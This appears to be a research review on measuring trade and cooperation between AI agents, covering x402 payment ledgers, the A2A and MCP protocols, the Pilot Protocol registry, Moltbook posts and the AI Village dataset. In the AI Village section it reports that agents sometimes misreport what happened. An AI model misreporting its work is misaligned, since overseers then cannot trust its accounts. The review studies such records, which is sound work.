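The researchers first had to decide which transfers to count, because nothing on the ledger marks a payment as x402. The USDC software records the same event whenever anyone uses a signed authorisation for any purpose. They counted a transfer only if it produced this event and was submitted by one of 30 listed x402 facilitators. Without the list, the total would have been $772 million. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that had ever submitted such an authorisation would have given $42.3 billion.

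Ling and colleagues next had to identify the payer. The ledger lists the facilitator's address as the sender of the transaction, so counting senders would make a few facilitators look like the buyers. The researchers instead used the address that had signed the authorisation. They then grouped addresses into clusters if the same unusual source had funded them or if they shared a pattern of characters too improbable to be an accident. They did not treat funding from exchanges and other services that fund many unrelated people as a link. Finally, they traced whether the money left the cluster.

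This gave three groups, whose shares depend heavily on whether one counts payments or dollars:

| Group | What the ledger establishes | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | An address paid itself, or the money stayed in a closed cluster | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one linked cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.4 million |
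| Unattributed | The study found no link between payer and recipient | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.8 million |

Nearly all the fictitious payments came from three wallets (accounts that hold the tokens), which paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and stopped within the same two seconds. The largest internal cluster belongs to the operator lnpay. Its 337 wallets, each funded with $40 or $50, made 31.6 million payments to one address, and 98.34% of the $415,765 it received went back to the original funder. Because a little money left the cluster, the researchers did not call these payments fictitious. They also made no claim about lnpay's intentions or any business it does off the ledger.

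Inflating the number of payments costs almost nothing. The facilitators pay the network fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about $355,583 for all 136.7 million payments. Operators have a reason to inflate the number, because public rankings sort services by it and promoters of some crypto tokens cite high traffic. The largest sustained fall in payments began on January 1, 2026, the day the main facilitator started charging a fee for each one.

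The researchers put the value of independent trade between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure includes everything they could not prove fictitious. That includes payments within internal clusters, since a company that manages wallets for its customers' agents might fund them all from one account. Without the internal payments, the upper figure is $12.8 million. The lower figure is the unattributed money that reached services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. The true value could be lower still, because a payer and a seller can be connected in ways the ledger doesn't show. The rest of the unattributed money went to recipients the researchers could not name, some of which may be private services with real customers.

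They also trained a model on people's judgements of which payers looked artificial, and it flagged 87.82% of the payers in the unattributed group. If those flags were right, the true figure would be nearer the lower end. But real agents also make small, regular, automated payments, and the judges may have mistaken some of them for fakes. The classification by money flow is more trustworthy because it does not depend on assumptions about how agents behave.

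### How much did AI agents pay?

Even a payment between strangers may involve no AI agent, because a simple script can go through the same steps. Hodge tried to estimate the agents' share, starting from the $52.7 million settled in 198.9 million transactions on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025.

Three screens removed payments that did not look like commerce: payments from an address to itself, bulk flows from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. That left $25.62 million. Hodge then applied two tests for agents. Payers passed the permissive test if their payments went through a facilitator, averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. To pass the strict test, payers also had to keep up this pattern for months, and either have registered in a public directory of agents or have paid more than one seller.

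The tests classed between 0.6% and 7.5% of the screened value as agentic:

- strict: 0.006 × $25.62 million = about $0.15 million
- permissive: 0.075 × $25.62 million = about $1.9 million

That is about 0.3% to 3.6% of the original $52.7 million. Hodge also estimates the agents' volume in 2026 at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which fits the strict test much better than the permissive one.

The requirement that amounts vary is based on the idea that a true agent explores different services, while a script keeps buying the same thing. Hodge acknowledges that this may miss agents with a single purpose. The design of x402 makes the problem worse, because the fixed-price scheme described in x402's *Exact* requires the buyer to sign for exactly the advertised amount. The page gives the example of weather data at a tenth of a cent. An AI agent that checks the weather before planning each delivery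 would pay that price every time and fail both tests.

Varied amounts don't prove exploration either. *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), by the ledger-data company Bitquery, describes a wallet on Base that made 13.2 million payments in 52 days, at 183,820 different prices, all to the same address. Its payments were small and varied, as the permissive test requires, but it was not shopping around. A service that charges by the amount of data or computing it supplies could produce such prices even if the customer were a simple script. Hodge's screens might well have removed this wallet because its seller had so few buyers, so the case casts more doubt on the reasoning than on the total.

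The one-dollar limit also excludes some agents. The mean price in Project Deal was $20.05, and an agent that bought only goods at around that price would not be counted. The estimate is best read as the value of payments that fit one assumption about how agents pay. Publishing the share without the variation requirement would show how much that assumption affects the estimate.

TRM Labs sells ledger analysis, and Hodge ends by calling for "agentic compliance", which such a company could supply. This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the argument that existing controls miss agents' payments. It is less of a reason to doubt the low estimate, since a higher one would better support the company's sales pitch.

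Payments between two agents would be only part of whatever agents really spend. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, by Levine, an investor at the venture capital firm a16z crypto, gives examples of what agents buy: web scraping at a cent per query, browser sessions and generated images. The sellers are companies whose software charges a listed price. An agent's choice to pay such a service is worth studying, but the deal may not involve a second agent.

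### Why the two measurements differ

Ling and colleagues check whether money reached an independent party, while Hodge checks whether a payment looks like commerce and then whether the payer looks like an agent. A script that buys data from a stranger should count as independent trade in Ling and colleagues' measure but not as an agent in Hodge's.

Their gross totals look similar partly by chance. Ling and colleagues found $44.1 million on Base and, using a looser rule, about $9.0 million on Solana, for a total of $53.2 million. Hodge included a third blockchain and a longer period and counted more payments, but found a slightly lower dollar total. Different lists of facilitators could explain this. One facilitator on Ling and colleagues' list, Meridian, handled nearly $3.0 million in only 114,180 payments, so leaving it out would noticeably lower the dollar total but barely change the count.

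The filters also flag different payments. By Hodge's description, the lnpay cluster could pass the ten-buyer screen, because 337 wallets look like 337 buyers. Ling and colleagues put its payments in the internal group because they traced the wallets' funding. A new service with six real customers would fail Hodge's screen but stay in Ling and colleagues' unattributed group. A researcher looking for independent trade would do better to start with the funding links and be especially careful about discarding small sellers, since most sellers in a young market are small.

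The measurements agree most closely on self-payment. *Opening Bell* (2026), by Copper, a company that holds crypto assets for clients, attributes 44% of about $52 million, or about $23 million, to Base wallets that paid themselves during one month. That is close to Ling and colleagues' figure for all fictitious payments, and it would account for most of the $27 million that Hodge's screens removed.

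The two low estimates, $187,861 and about $150,000, are similar but do not confirm each other, because they could consist of largely different payments. One counts money that reached sellers in a catalogue, and the other counts money from payers with a certain pattern of behaviour.

Other totals vary even more. Levine found three for the same 30-day period: $24 million as reported, about $3 million on the ledger, and $1.6 million after an analyst removed suspected self-dealing. Bitquery counted $2.59 billion in August 2026 because it included every payment with this kind of signature on five blockchains. One contract for moving money between blockchains received 88% of that sum. A total for x402 is therefore hard to interpret without its dates, blockchains and counting rule.

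### What a settlement leaves out

If an agent asks ten services for quotes and rejects nine, the ledger records only the one purchase. The other nine services may have logged the requests, but those logs can't show whether the agent found the price too high, ran out of budget or crashed. The fixed-price scheme has no counter-offers, so even a complete record of the exchange would contain no haggling.

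Researchers could recover some of an agent's alternatives from outside the ledger. Coinbase's catalogue lists services with their prices and payment addresses, so anyone who saved copies could check whether a cheaper service was on offer when an agent bought. But the catalogue poorly reflects the choices agents really had. Ling and colleagues found that its 25,163 entries for Base led to only 811 recipients, and two addresses accounted for over three-quarters of the entries. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the entries, only 474 returned a request for payment.

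Payment records also don't include the reason for a purchase. One agent might pay one cent after comparing several services, and another might make an identical payment because a seller tricked it. The facilitator may have the stated purpose of a payment, but not the principal's instructions or the model's reasoning. Coinbase's facilitator handled 63.54% of the payments on Base, so Coinbase may have seen the stated purpose of most of them.

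Above all, the ledger can't show whether a promise was broken. In the x402 sequence, the service settles the payment before it sends the result. If it sends nothing, or sends bad data, the settlement looks the same as one for good data. IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), a draft for a different web payment standard, explicitly provides for cases in which a server verifies a payment and then denies access under its own policy. The ledger can also miss failures on the buyer's side, because an agent that promises to buy and never pays leaves no entry.

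Measuring how often parties keep their promises requires counting the deals they made as well as the deals they completed. *BazaarBench* calculates its completion rate by dividing the number of completed transactions by the number that the simulated buyers and sellers had committed to. A list of settlements provides something like the first number but not the second, so a ledger with 95 payments may reflect 95 agreements or 200.

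### Cooperation outcomes that researchers could still build

Repeat dealing is the easiest outcome to measure from payment records. A researcher can see whether a buyer returns to a seller, how soon, and whether it switches to another seller. Bitquery found that only 4.6% of Base sellers with one to nine payments in July 2026 received any payment in August, compared with 96.8% of those with at least a thousand.

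Fake trade also produces long relationships. Ling and colleagues found that payers in the fictitious group stayed active for a median of 220 days, against 16 days for payers of advertised services. A researcher who treated long relationships as a sign of trust without first removing clusters of linked wallets would rank wallets paying themselves among the most trusting customers on the network.

Once the clusters are removed, a returning buyer is weak evidence that the seller delivered. The buyer pays for each request separately and can leave at any time, so it has little reason to continue if it receives nothing, but a badly written script might keep paying. Researchers could check delivery by making small purchases themselves. At a few cents per request, they could test hundreds of services, note which ones failed to deliver, and check the ledger to see whether other buyers left those sellers.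 This would measure how buyers respond to bad service, which is closer to the retaliation and forgiveness in repeated laboratory games than a count of returning customers is.

Ling and colleagues found that payments from one address to another rarely had a counterpart in the opposite direction, with a measured reciprocity of 0.025. They note that ordinary shops and their customers produce the same pattern, so the low figure does not suggest that the agents are uncooperative. However, the data offer little material for studying partners who take turns helping each other.

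Refunds would be more informative, because a seller that returns money gives up an immediate gain. The basic x402 payment has no refund step, so a seller has to send the money back in a separate transfer. A researcher would then have to distinguish that transfer from an operator moving funds between its own wallets.

In escrow, a program holds the payment until the deal is finished, so the record shows how the deal ended. Bitquery found one such system for merchant checkouts on Base. In August 2026 it recorded 168,506 authorised payments, 168,413 collected by the seller, 109 cancelled before collection and 70 refunded. Bitquery infers that buyers are keeping what they buy. But the main processor's payments averaged about $32, far more than the fractions of a cent that Bitquery associates with agents, so many of these buyers may have been people. Some might also have been unhappy but unable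 to get a refund.

A proposed standard for jobs between agents, ERC-8183, would produce a more useful record. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes it as much like the Agent Commerce Protocol, with an evaluator whose verdict releases the client's deposit to the contractor or returns it to the client. The paper also argues that as a good reputation brings an agent larger jobs, it becomes more valuable to keep and more tempting to exploit. Researchers could look for such exploitation in escrow records by checking whether rejections increase when a contractor with a good history starts to receive larger payments. They would still need to know whether the evaluator was independent, and the contractor could drop its old identity after cheating.

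Public reviews might have filled some of the gap if reviewers had tied them to real payments. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 123,000 reviews of agents on Base and found that only 770, or 0.6%, cited a proof of payment. Its checks for coordinated fake reviewers flagged 713 of those, leaving 57. Reviewers also write the proof themselves, and nobody verifies it. A researcher could match the 57 to settlements one by one, but they are too few to support general conclusions about agents' conduct.

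Better records are technically possible. The x402 documentation describes an optional extension that lets a service sign its price offers and, after a successful request, a receipt. An agent that kept both would have evidence of the offers it turned down and the deliveries the service acknowledged, though a receipt would not prove that the data were good. The standard payment confirmation provides less evidence, and Serafini (2026) objects in *x402 Cryptographic Receipts* that an auditor cannot validate a stored confirmation without contacting the facilitator. Buyers and sellers would keep the signed offers and receipts unless they chose to publish them, so a researcher would need to ask for them, as with any other private log.

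## Messages carried by agent communication protocols

An x402 payment request can include a price but not a counter-offer, so agents that need to discuss terms use other interoperability protocols. The two main ones are Agent2Agent (A2A), which passes tasks and messages between agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools such as databases and calendars. Google published A2A in April 2025. According to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026), A2A's maintainers froze version 1.0 on March 12, 2026, and the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation on August 17.

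A single purchase can use both A2A and MCP. In the mixer example, the bakery's agent could ask for a price and a delivery date through A2A, and the dealer's agent could look up the van schedule through MCP before answering. The A2A messages would contain the promise to deliver on the 18th. The MCP log would stay with the dealer's side and could show which schedule the agent had read before making that promise.

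### One A2A exchange, field by field

Suppose the bakery's and the dealer's agents had bargained directly through A2A instead of on a marketplace. Under the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the exchange could go like this:

1. The bakery's agent downloads the dealer's agent card, a file that describes the agent. The card must include a name, a description, a version number, a web address and a list of skills. The name of the organisation behind the agent is optional, and so is a cryptographic signature.
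2. The bakery's agent sends a message offering $1,200. The message must have an identifier, which the sender creates, a role, and at least one part containing text, a file or structured data.
3. The dealer's agent opens a task, the protocol's unit of work, and gives it an identifier and a status. It sets the status to "input required" and attaches a message proposing $1,500 with a warranty.
4. The bakery's agent replies with a new message that includes the task identifier, which ties the reply to this negotiation. The agents go back and forth until the bakery's agent accepts $1,400.
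5. The dealer's agent sets the status to "completed" and attaches the order confirmation as an artifact, the protocol's term for an output.

A2A has no standard field for a price, an offer or an acceptance. One dealer's agent might write its offer as a sentence and another might send structured data with its own labels, so a researcher with records of a thousand negotiations would still have to extract the prices from the content of the messages. Developers can add more precise fields through extensions, but these help only where both agents support them.

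Other fields are easy to misread. The role "user" marks a message from the side that opened the exchange to the agent that answers, even if no person was involved. "Completed" means the dealer's agent has marked the task finished, though the mixer could still arrive late. "Rejected" means an agent declined the whole task, so the dealer's refusal of $1,200 would appear only in the content of a message.

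The table compares the standard fields with what a study of cooperation needs.

| What a study needs | Where A2A puts it |
|---|---|
| Identity of the answering agent | Name and version in its card; organisation optional |
| Identity of the side that opened the exchange | Login credentials outside the message format; no card required |
| Model behind each agent | No standard field |
| Principals' instructions and agents' options | No standard field |
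| Refused offers | Message content, if someone kept it |
| Times of offers | No time field in messages; optional in a task's status |
| Outcome | Task status; the output is optional |
| Whether each side kept the agreement | No standard field |

Most of these gaps are deliberate. Ghumare explains that A2A treats agents as opaque to each other, so neither sees the other's model, tools, memory or plans. This suits companies that want to trade without exposing their systems. The protocol also lets ordinary applications send requests, so the party that opens an exchange may not be an AI agent.

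A2A makes it easier to match the two sides' logs, because both copies of a message have the same message identifier and both sides know the task identifier. A researcher who obtained the bakery's log and the dealer's log could line them up without comparing times and wording. Logs from different versions of the protocol need some translation first. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, which documents an older form, calls the body of a message "content", while version 1.0 calls it "parts".

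### Each side keeps its own copy

Agent communication protocols give messages a common format but do not collect them in a shared archive. When a bakery's agent and a dealer's agent communicate without a marketplace between them, each side keeps or deletes its own copy of the messages.

Tasks in the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol have a history field, but the agent answering the request decides which messages go into it, and messages sent before the task opened may be missing. The agent may also answer a simple request directly without opening a task. If a seller's agent turned down a first offer this way, the failed negotiation would leave no task record, while a completed sale might leave a full history. A researcher who collected only tasks could overestimate how often negotiations succeed.

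Ghumare notes that tasks are stored in the computer's working memory by default, so a restart erases them unless the operator has chosen a database. The other side's copy can also have gaps, because an agent that loses its connection while following a task may miss updates.

Outsiders cannot look tasks up, because the A2A specification requires servers to show callers only the tasks they are authorised to see. It also recommends giving the same answer for a forbidden task as for one that doesn't exist, which prevents anyone from counting tasks by guessing identifiers. The bakery's agent, however, could request a list of the tasks it was authorised to see on the dealer's system, with whatever history the dealer's agent had kept. Researchers could recruit businesses willing to retrieve and share such lists, though the lists would also contain the counterparties' messages.

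An MCP call, by contrast, contains the name of a tool and the values the agent supplies, such as "get_weather" and "New York", and the reply contains the result, as the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes. An AI agent may be running behind the tool, but no standard field distinguishes it from a simple program. MCP logs could therefore include dealings between agents that look like ordinary database queries.

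MCP calls have also become harder to group. The July 2026 revision removed the protocol's session identifier, so each request is now independent of the others, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A shop that needs to remember a customer's basket can issue a basket number, which the agent sends back with each later call. A researcher would have to learn each shop's system to reconstruct a purchase. If the connection breaks during a call, the revision also requires the agent to resend the call under a new number, so a log can show two orders when the agent meant to place one.

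### What the specifications require

Technical specifications use "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options. A company can therefore comply with either protocol without keeping a transcript, although the law may require it to keep logs.

| Kind of record | A2A | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Required for each task and message | Required for each request |
| Log of activity | Recommended for security events and sensitive operations | Recommended: the agent's side should log tool use for audits |
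| Tracing across systems | Recommended | Optional |
| Retention period | Left to the operator | None in the rules for tools |
| Shared archive | None | None |

MCP's logging feature lets a tool's server send diagnostic messages, such as a notice of a failed database connection, to the program that called it. The Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) allows the server to send these messages only if the caller asks for them, lets the caller keep or discard them, and bars them from containing passwords or information that identifies a person. The July 2026 revision deprecated the feature, so it still works but new software should not adopt it. Researchers lose little from this change because the feature never kept a record of dealings.

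The recommended replacements include OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing. A trace is a set of linked, timed records that shows how one request moved through several programs. The request carries a trace identifier, which each program adds to its own record, so someone with access to all the records can join them. The A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends that both sides take part in tracing and log the task and trace identifiers. A standards document from the Model Context Protocol project specifies where the trace identifier goes in a request but does not require anyone to send one.

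Software can support tracing without operators having switched it on. *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests* (Kludex, 2026) added tracing to MCP's Python toolkit in March 2026, but the toolkit records nothing until the operator sets up a system to receive the data. For the Go programming language, *mcp* (pkg.go.dev, 2026) documents a package that joins the caller's and the tool's records into a single trace.

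Ghumare reports that developers complain that when an A2A request leads an agent to call MCP tools, each layer is still traced separately. In the mixer example, the delivery promise could be in one trace and the schedule lookup in another, with nothing to connect them. Even a joined trace may contain only times, tool names and error codes, so a researcher who wants to study bargaining would first need to check whether it includes message content.

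### What encryption hides, and from whom

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol requires encryption for all production use. A network provider carrying the traffic can see which computers connected, when, and roughly how much data they exchanged, but it cannot read the messages. The agents at either end must decrypt the messages to act on them, so their operators can log everything. Researchers therefore cannot study negotiations by watching network traffic, but they can ask the operators for their logs.

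Some companies also route their agents' traffic through a gateway, a program that checks requests on their way in or out. If the company lets the gateway decrypt the traffic, records can accumulate there too. IBM's *OpenTelemetry Integration* describes one such product, ContextForge, which starts a trace record for every web request it receives.

Since July 2026, MCP requests sent over the web must include the request type and tool name in a header, separate from the message body. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement explains that this lets gateways route and authorise requests without reading the body. A gateway could log that an agent called a tool named "search" at a certain time without storing what it searched for. Such logs would be less sensitive than transcripts and might be easier to share. They could show how often an agent switched between suppliers' tools, but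 not what terms the suppliers offered.

### The Pilot Protocol study

*Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) attempts to study relations between agents from metadata alone. The agents use Pilot Protocol, which gives each of them a virtual address and encrypts their messages so that even the network's operator cannot read them. Agents are private by default, and two of them can communicate only after completing a handshake through a central registry, which then lists a "trust link" between them. Calin took a single snapshot of the registry on February 11, 2026. It listed 626 agents, their links, and the skills some of them claimed.

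Leaving aside agents' links to themselves, there were 1,567 links between distinct agents. Calin calculated two main measures from them:

- **Clustering** was 0.373. For each agent, this is the share of pairs among its contacts that are also linked to each other, and the figure is the average over all agents. A random network with the same number of agents and links would have a value of about 0.008.
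- **The largest component** had 412 agents, or 65.8% of the total. A component is a group in which a chain of links connects every agent to every other.

Links were also unevenly spread. Agents most often had three, and the most any agent had was 39. Calin concludes that by deciding for themselves whom to trust, the agents formed a society that nobody had designed and that resembles human social networks in some ways.

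The snapshot doesn't support this conclusion. A trust link is permission to make contact, and Calin acknowledges that the data don't show which links are busy and which are dormant. Two linked agents could never exchange a message, or could use the link to deceive each other. The study has no data on offers, agreements or outcomes, so nobody could compare its results with a cooperation score.

The request count that Calin cites as a sign of activity could have built up without any agent contacting another. The registry had handled 149,170 requests since it last restarted, or about 238 per agent, but these include the automatic signals that agents send every 30 seconds to show that they are online. An agent sends 238 such signals in about two hours.

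Of the 626 agents, 401 (64%) had a trust link to themselves, which serves no purpose in communication. Calin suggests that the agents may have been testing the handshake, that self-trust may signal readiness, or that set-up scripts may have configured each agent to trust a list of addresses that included its own. Such scripts could also explain much of the clustering. If an owner starts six agents and gives each the full list of six addresses, the agents will form six self-links and 15 links between distinct agents, and every agent's contacts will all trust each other.

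Two other findings fit this explanation. The registry assigns addresses in order, and Calin found many links between agents with adjacent or nearly adjacent addresses. Calin compares this to people befriending those who live nearby, but a batch of agents started by one owner would produce the same pattern. The largest component is also smaller than it would be in a random network with the same average number of links, where it would include about 99% of the agents. The real links were concentrated in separate groups, as they would be if many came from separate batches.

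The difference matters because links within one owner's batch do not connect different principals. If the registry recorded when each link formed and which operator registered each agent, researchers could help settle the question by removing links within batches, much as Ling and colleagues separated payments within linked wallets, and recalculating the clustering. The registry does not expose historical data, so this would require new data or help from the registry's operator.

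The claim that agents joined on their own is also hard to verify. According to Calin, most were instances of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and found and installed Pilot Protocol without human direction. Yet Calin says that people had deployed a minority of the agents for testing or research, and that these cannot be identified from the metadata. Calin, who created the protocol and whose company, Vulture Labs, runs the network, has an interest in showing that agents choose it.

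Calin's evidence that agents specialise comes from labels such as "analytics" or "recipes", which agents applied to themselves and nobody checked. Calin grouped the labels by meaning but left whether agents with similar labels link to each other for future work. The 264 agents with no label are not evidence for or against specialisation.

The study is more useful as an example of what a central registry can record. An operator that also logged the times and sizes of encrypted messages, as Calin proposes for later research, could measure how often agents answer each other and whether they return to the same partners. Researchers would still need other evidence to tell whether two agents stopped exchanging messages because one had cheated the other or because they had finished their work.

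### Counting agents and counting exchanges

A2A has no equivalent of Pilot Protocol's registry. Ghumare notes that agents publish their cards at a standard location on their own websites, and that companies can also build or buy catalogues. A researcher could request a card from many websites and count the replies. The count would miss agents that operate only inside companies and would include agents that nobody uses. A listed service may not work, as Coinbase's x402 catalogue showed.

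The figures that the protocols' supporters publish mostly measure adoption. MCP's release announcement reports nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main software toolkits. One company's automated systems may download the same toolkit many times a day, and a download does not show that any agent used the toolkit. Ghumare reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, but an organisation can support a protocol without sending any messages through it. Manufact, a company quoted in the MCP announcement, hosts "thousands of MCP servers", which is a count of places an agent could connect to.

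Only one figure in the announcement comes close to measuring use. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, says that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. These are real requests, but they come from agents using a tool, so they are little evidence of how often agents deal with other principals' agents.

Request counts can also exaggerate the number of exchanges. An A2A agent can check on a task by repeatedly requesting its status, and if it did so every ten seconds during a 20-minute job, it would make 120 requests about one task. Automatic notifications may also arrive more than once. A better method would count each task identifier once, add exchanges that ended without a task, and exclude those in which the same owner ran both sides. The agents' operators have most of the data for this, but they may not know who owns the other agent.

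## Public sites where agents write to one another

Companies keep most logs of agents' messages private, but some agents write publicly. Researchers have copied this writing from a social network for agents, a long-running experiment whose organisers publish its data, public software projects, and a German wiki that agents used without permission. These collections are large, but in much of the text agents aren't dealing with one another, and when they are, they often work for the same owner.

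### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It looks much like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called "submolts", comment on each other's posts and vote on them, while people may only read. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site had more than 2.6 million registered agents by February 12. Far fewer have ever posted. Meta bought the site on March 10.

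Agents reach Moltbook through OpenClaw, the framework that most agents in the Pilot Protocol study also used. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a person installs an add-on and confirms by email and a post on X that the agent is theirs. The agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follows it, which may mean reading the feed, commenting or writing a post. People can also tell their agents what to write.

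Researchers can mistake Moltbook's rules for the agents' own habits, because the agents follow the site's checklist. On February 8, Moltbook limited each new agent to three posts and 20 comments in its first 24 hours. The average number of actions on an agent's first day fell from 32.91 to 3.96. A researcher who didn't know about the limit might conclude that the newer agents were less sociable than the earlier ones.

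Zerhoudi and colleagues could detect such effects because the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had saved 41 dated copies of Moltbook's instruction files. Anyone can therefore read part of the instructions layer, which is usually private, but not the instructions each agent received from its own principal.

### Two collections of Moltbook posts

*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of data from Moltbook that anyone can download under an open licence. The software that collects the data reads the site through its API, its interface for other programs. It requests the 50 newest posts every two minutes and updates agents' profiles every 15 minutes. It never posts, comments or votes, so it does not affect the conversations it records.

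The release covers 78 days, up to April 14, 2026. It contains 2,615,098 posts by 175,886 agents, but only 1,213,007 comments.

Some of the gaps come from the collection schedule. The software collects at most 50 posts every two minutes, or 36,000 a day. A typical day in March or April had 20,421 posts, so the software probably collected almost all posts from those months. Gautam and colleagues estimate that it captured fewer than 10% of the 371,085 posts that agents published on February 9.

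Comments in the archive are much less complete. Moltbook's counters show that 728,759 of the archived posts had received comments, but the archive has at least one comment for only 173,157 (23.8%) of them. If an agent's question has no answer in the archive, the other agents may have ignored it, or the software may have missed the reply.

Zerhoudi and colleagues separately collected 1,312,238 posts and about 6.7 million comments over 40 days, from January 27 to March 9. That is more than five times as many comments as the archive has, in roughly half the time. Moltbook's API does not return long comment threads in full, so they went back to 7,243 heavily discussed posts to collect the deeper replies. Their collection is better than the archive for studying conversations, but it ends too early to follow changes into April, which the archive covers.

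The collections also differ on the site's busiest days. In the archive, the peak is on February 9, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a surge on February 11 and 12, when agents published up to 148,897 posts a day. Researchers studying how agents reacted to a particular event in those weeks should check their results in both collections.

### How much of Moltbook is conversation

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 59.6% of posts on Moltbook received no comments. When a post did get comments, the first typically arrived within a minute, but in 85.6% of the threads no comment received a reply, and in 91.4% the original poster never came back to comment.

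They also examined whether comments responded to what a post argued. A language model trained on human debates and social media sorted the relations between messages into four types:

| Relation to the earlier message | Share |
|---|---|
| Supports it | 34.18% |
| Rephrases it | 1.26% |
| Disagrees with it | 0.01% |
| No argumentative connection | 64.55% |

This is good evidence that Moltbook has little debate, but weaker evidence about cooperation. If one agent offers a data file for $20 and another replies "I'll take it", the reply neither supports nor disputes a claim, so a successful sale could count as having no argumentative connection. The share of disagreement is also suspiciously low, at one relation in 10,000, and this may be because a model trained on human arguments doesn't recognise how agents disagree.

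Reciprocity is a simpler measure. If agent A comments on a post by agent B, that creates a link from A to B, which is reciprocal if B also comments on something by A. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 1,151,825 links and 18,855 pairs of agents with links in both directions. Each pair accounts for two links, so 3.3% of the links were reciprocal (2 × 18,855 / 1,151,825).

Gautam and colleagues report 5.85% reciprocity for the archive, but they count 1,774 mutual pairs among 127,238 links, which would give 2.8% by the same formula. Li and colleagues studied 122,438 posts from about the first five days and also found low reciprocity, with interaction concentrated around a few prominent agents. Their measure is slightly different because their network included replies to comments as well as comments on posts.

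Missing comments make reciprocity look lower than it is. If a collection contains a random half of all links, it will contain both directions of a mutual pair only a quarter of the time, so the measured reciprocity will be half the true value. Differences between Moltbook studies may therefore reflect how many comments each one collected.

Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3% reciprocity with 30–60% in human online communities and 22% on Twitter. The Twitter figure is a poor comparison because it counts users who follow each other, and following takes one click and lasts until someone undoes it. The gap with the other communities is probably too large for missing comments alone to explain. As with the x402 payments on Base, though, low reciprocity does not mean that agents are uncooperative, because an agent on Moltbook picks posts from a feed and may never see one by the agent that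 commented on its own.

### Looking for bargains and promises in public posts

A public post can record the wording of an offer, a refusal or a promise, and when the agent published it. If two agents bargained entirely in one thread, that thread would be as useful as a marketplace's transcript of their messages.

*Form Without Function* counts 519,297 threads with comments, and the post's author took part in 44,653 of them. At most that many threads can contain a negotiation between an author and a commenter, and most are probably ordinary chat. A longer negotiation might have an offer in the post, a counter-offer in a comment, a revised offer in reply and then an acceptance. Only about 2,345 threads are deep enough for each of those messages to answer the one before, although the collection may lack some deep replies because of the API's limits.

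Agents also have little reason to keep a promise on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that agents get no reward for taking part. The site gives them points called karma, which could in principle work as a reputation, but karma has almost no connection with what an agent does. The agent with the most karma had written only four posts.

A thread usually doesn't show whether an agent kept a promise, because that depends on what happened elsewhere. If an agent offered to test another agent's code, for example, the thread may end before the test. The archive also doesn't collect private messages, so if agents met in public and agreed on terms in private, it would contain only the start of their negotiation.

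Payments are a partial exception. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 Ethereum addresses in Moltbook's text and confirmed that 3,529 had a transaction history. If an agent promised to send tokens to one of these addresses, a researcher could search the blockchain for a payment of the right amount at the right time. A match would not prove that the agent had sent the payment. Such promises would also be hard to find, because a keyword filter marks 64.1% of the archive's posts as related to cryptocurrency and many agents posted the same text repeatedly.

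The model behind most agents is unknown. Only 1.5% of agents name a model in their profiles, and 89% of those name Claude. These statements are unverified, and owners who mention a model may differ from those who don't.

### The AI Village

The models behind the agents are known in the AI Village, where agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have worked in a shared environment since April 2, 2025. Its organiser, AI Digest, lets anyone read the group chat on its website. Researchers who want the underlying data must apply and describe how they plan to use it. Under the terms in AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, researchers may not train AI systems on the data without written permission or try to identify individuals, and they must report their publications.

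The dataset has about 123,000 chat messages and 1.14 million steps in which an agent used its computer, so chat is about a tenth of the records. Some of the messages are from people, but each message is labeled with its speaker, so researchers can remove those. Most of the other records show an agent working with software, though an agent could also be interacting with another agent when it sends an email or edits a shared document.

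The computer records make this dataset useful for studying promises. If an agent tells the group that it will finish a spreadsheet by noon and later says it has, the chat contains both statements with their times, and the screenshots show whether the agent opened the file and what it changed. AI Digest warns that agents sometimes misreport what happened and advises researchers to verify the agents' accounts. A researcher could use the screenshots to distinguish work an agent never started from work it tried to do and wrongly believed it had finished.

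These would mostly be promises between teammates, because AI Digest runs all the agents and usually sets one village-wide goal at a time. Some agents have also had individual goals, which are described in the data. Where two of these goals conflicted, researchers could see whether the agents compromised, though both agents would still have been working for the same organisation.

The record is nearly complete, but it leaves out the exact prompts the models received. AI Digest says it may release those separately to vetted researchers. It has also removed passwords and hidden some screenshots that contained personal information, many of them by mistake.

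AI Digest has revised the agents' instructions, tools and memory over time, and it publishes a dated list of these revisions. Researchers should check this list before attributing a change in the agents' behavior to a new model. For example, if agents began to answer each other's requests more often one week, the cause could be a new instruction that took effect that week.

### Coding agents on GitHub

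Unlike the AI Village, *AgentLogs* records agents in ordinary use. GitHub is a website where developers store and share code. They can assign a task to GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which edits the code, runs commands and proposes the result as a "pull request" for the project's developers to accept or reject.

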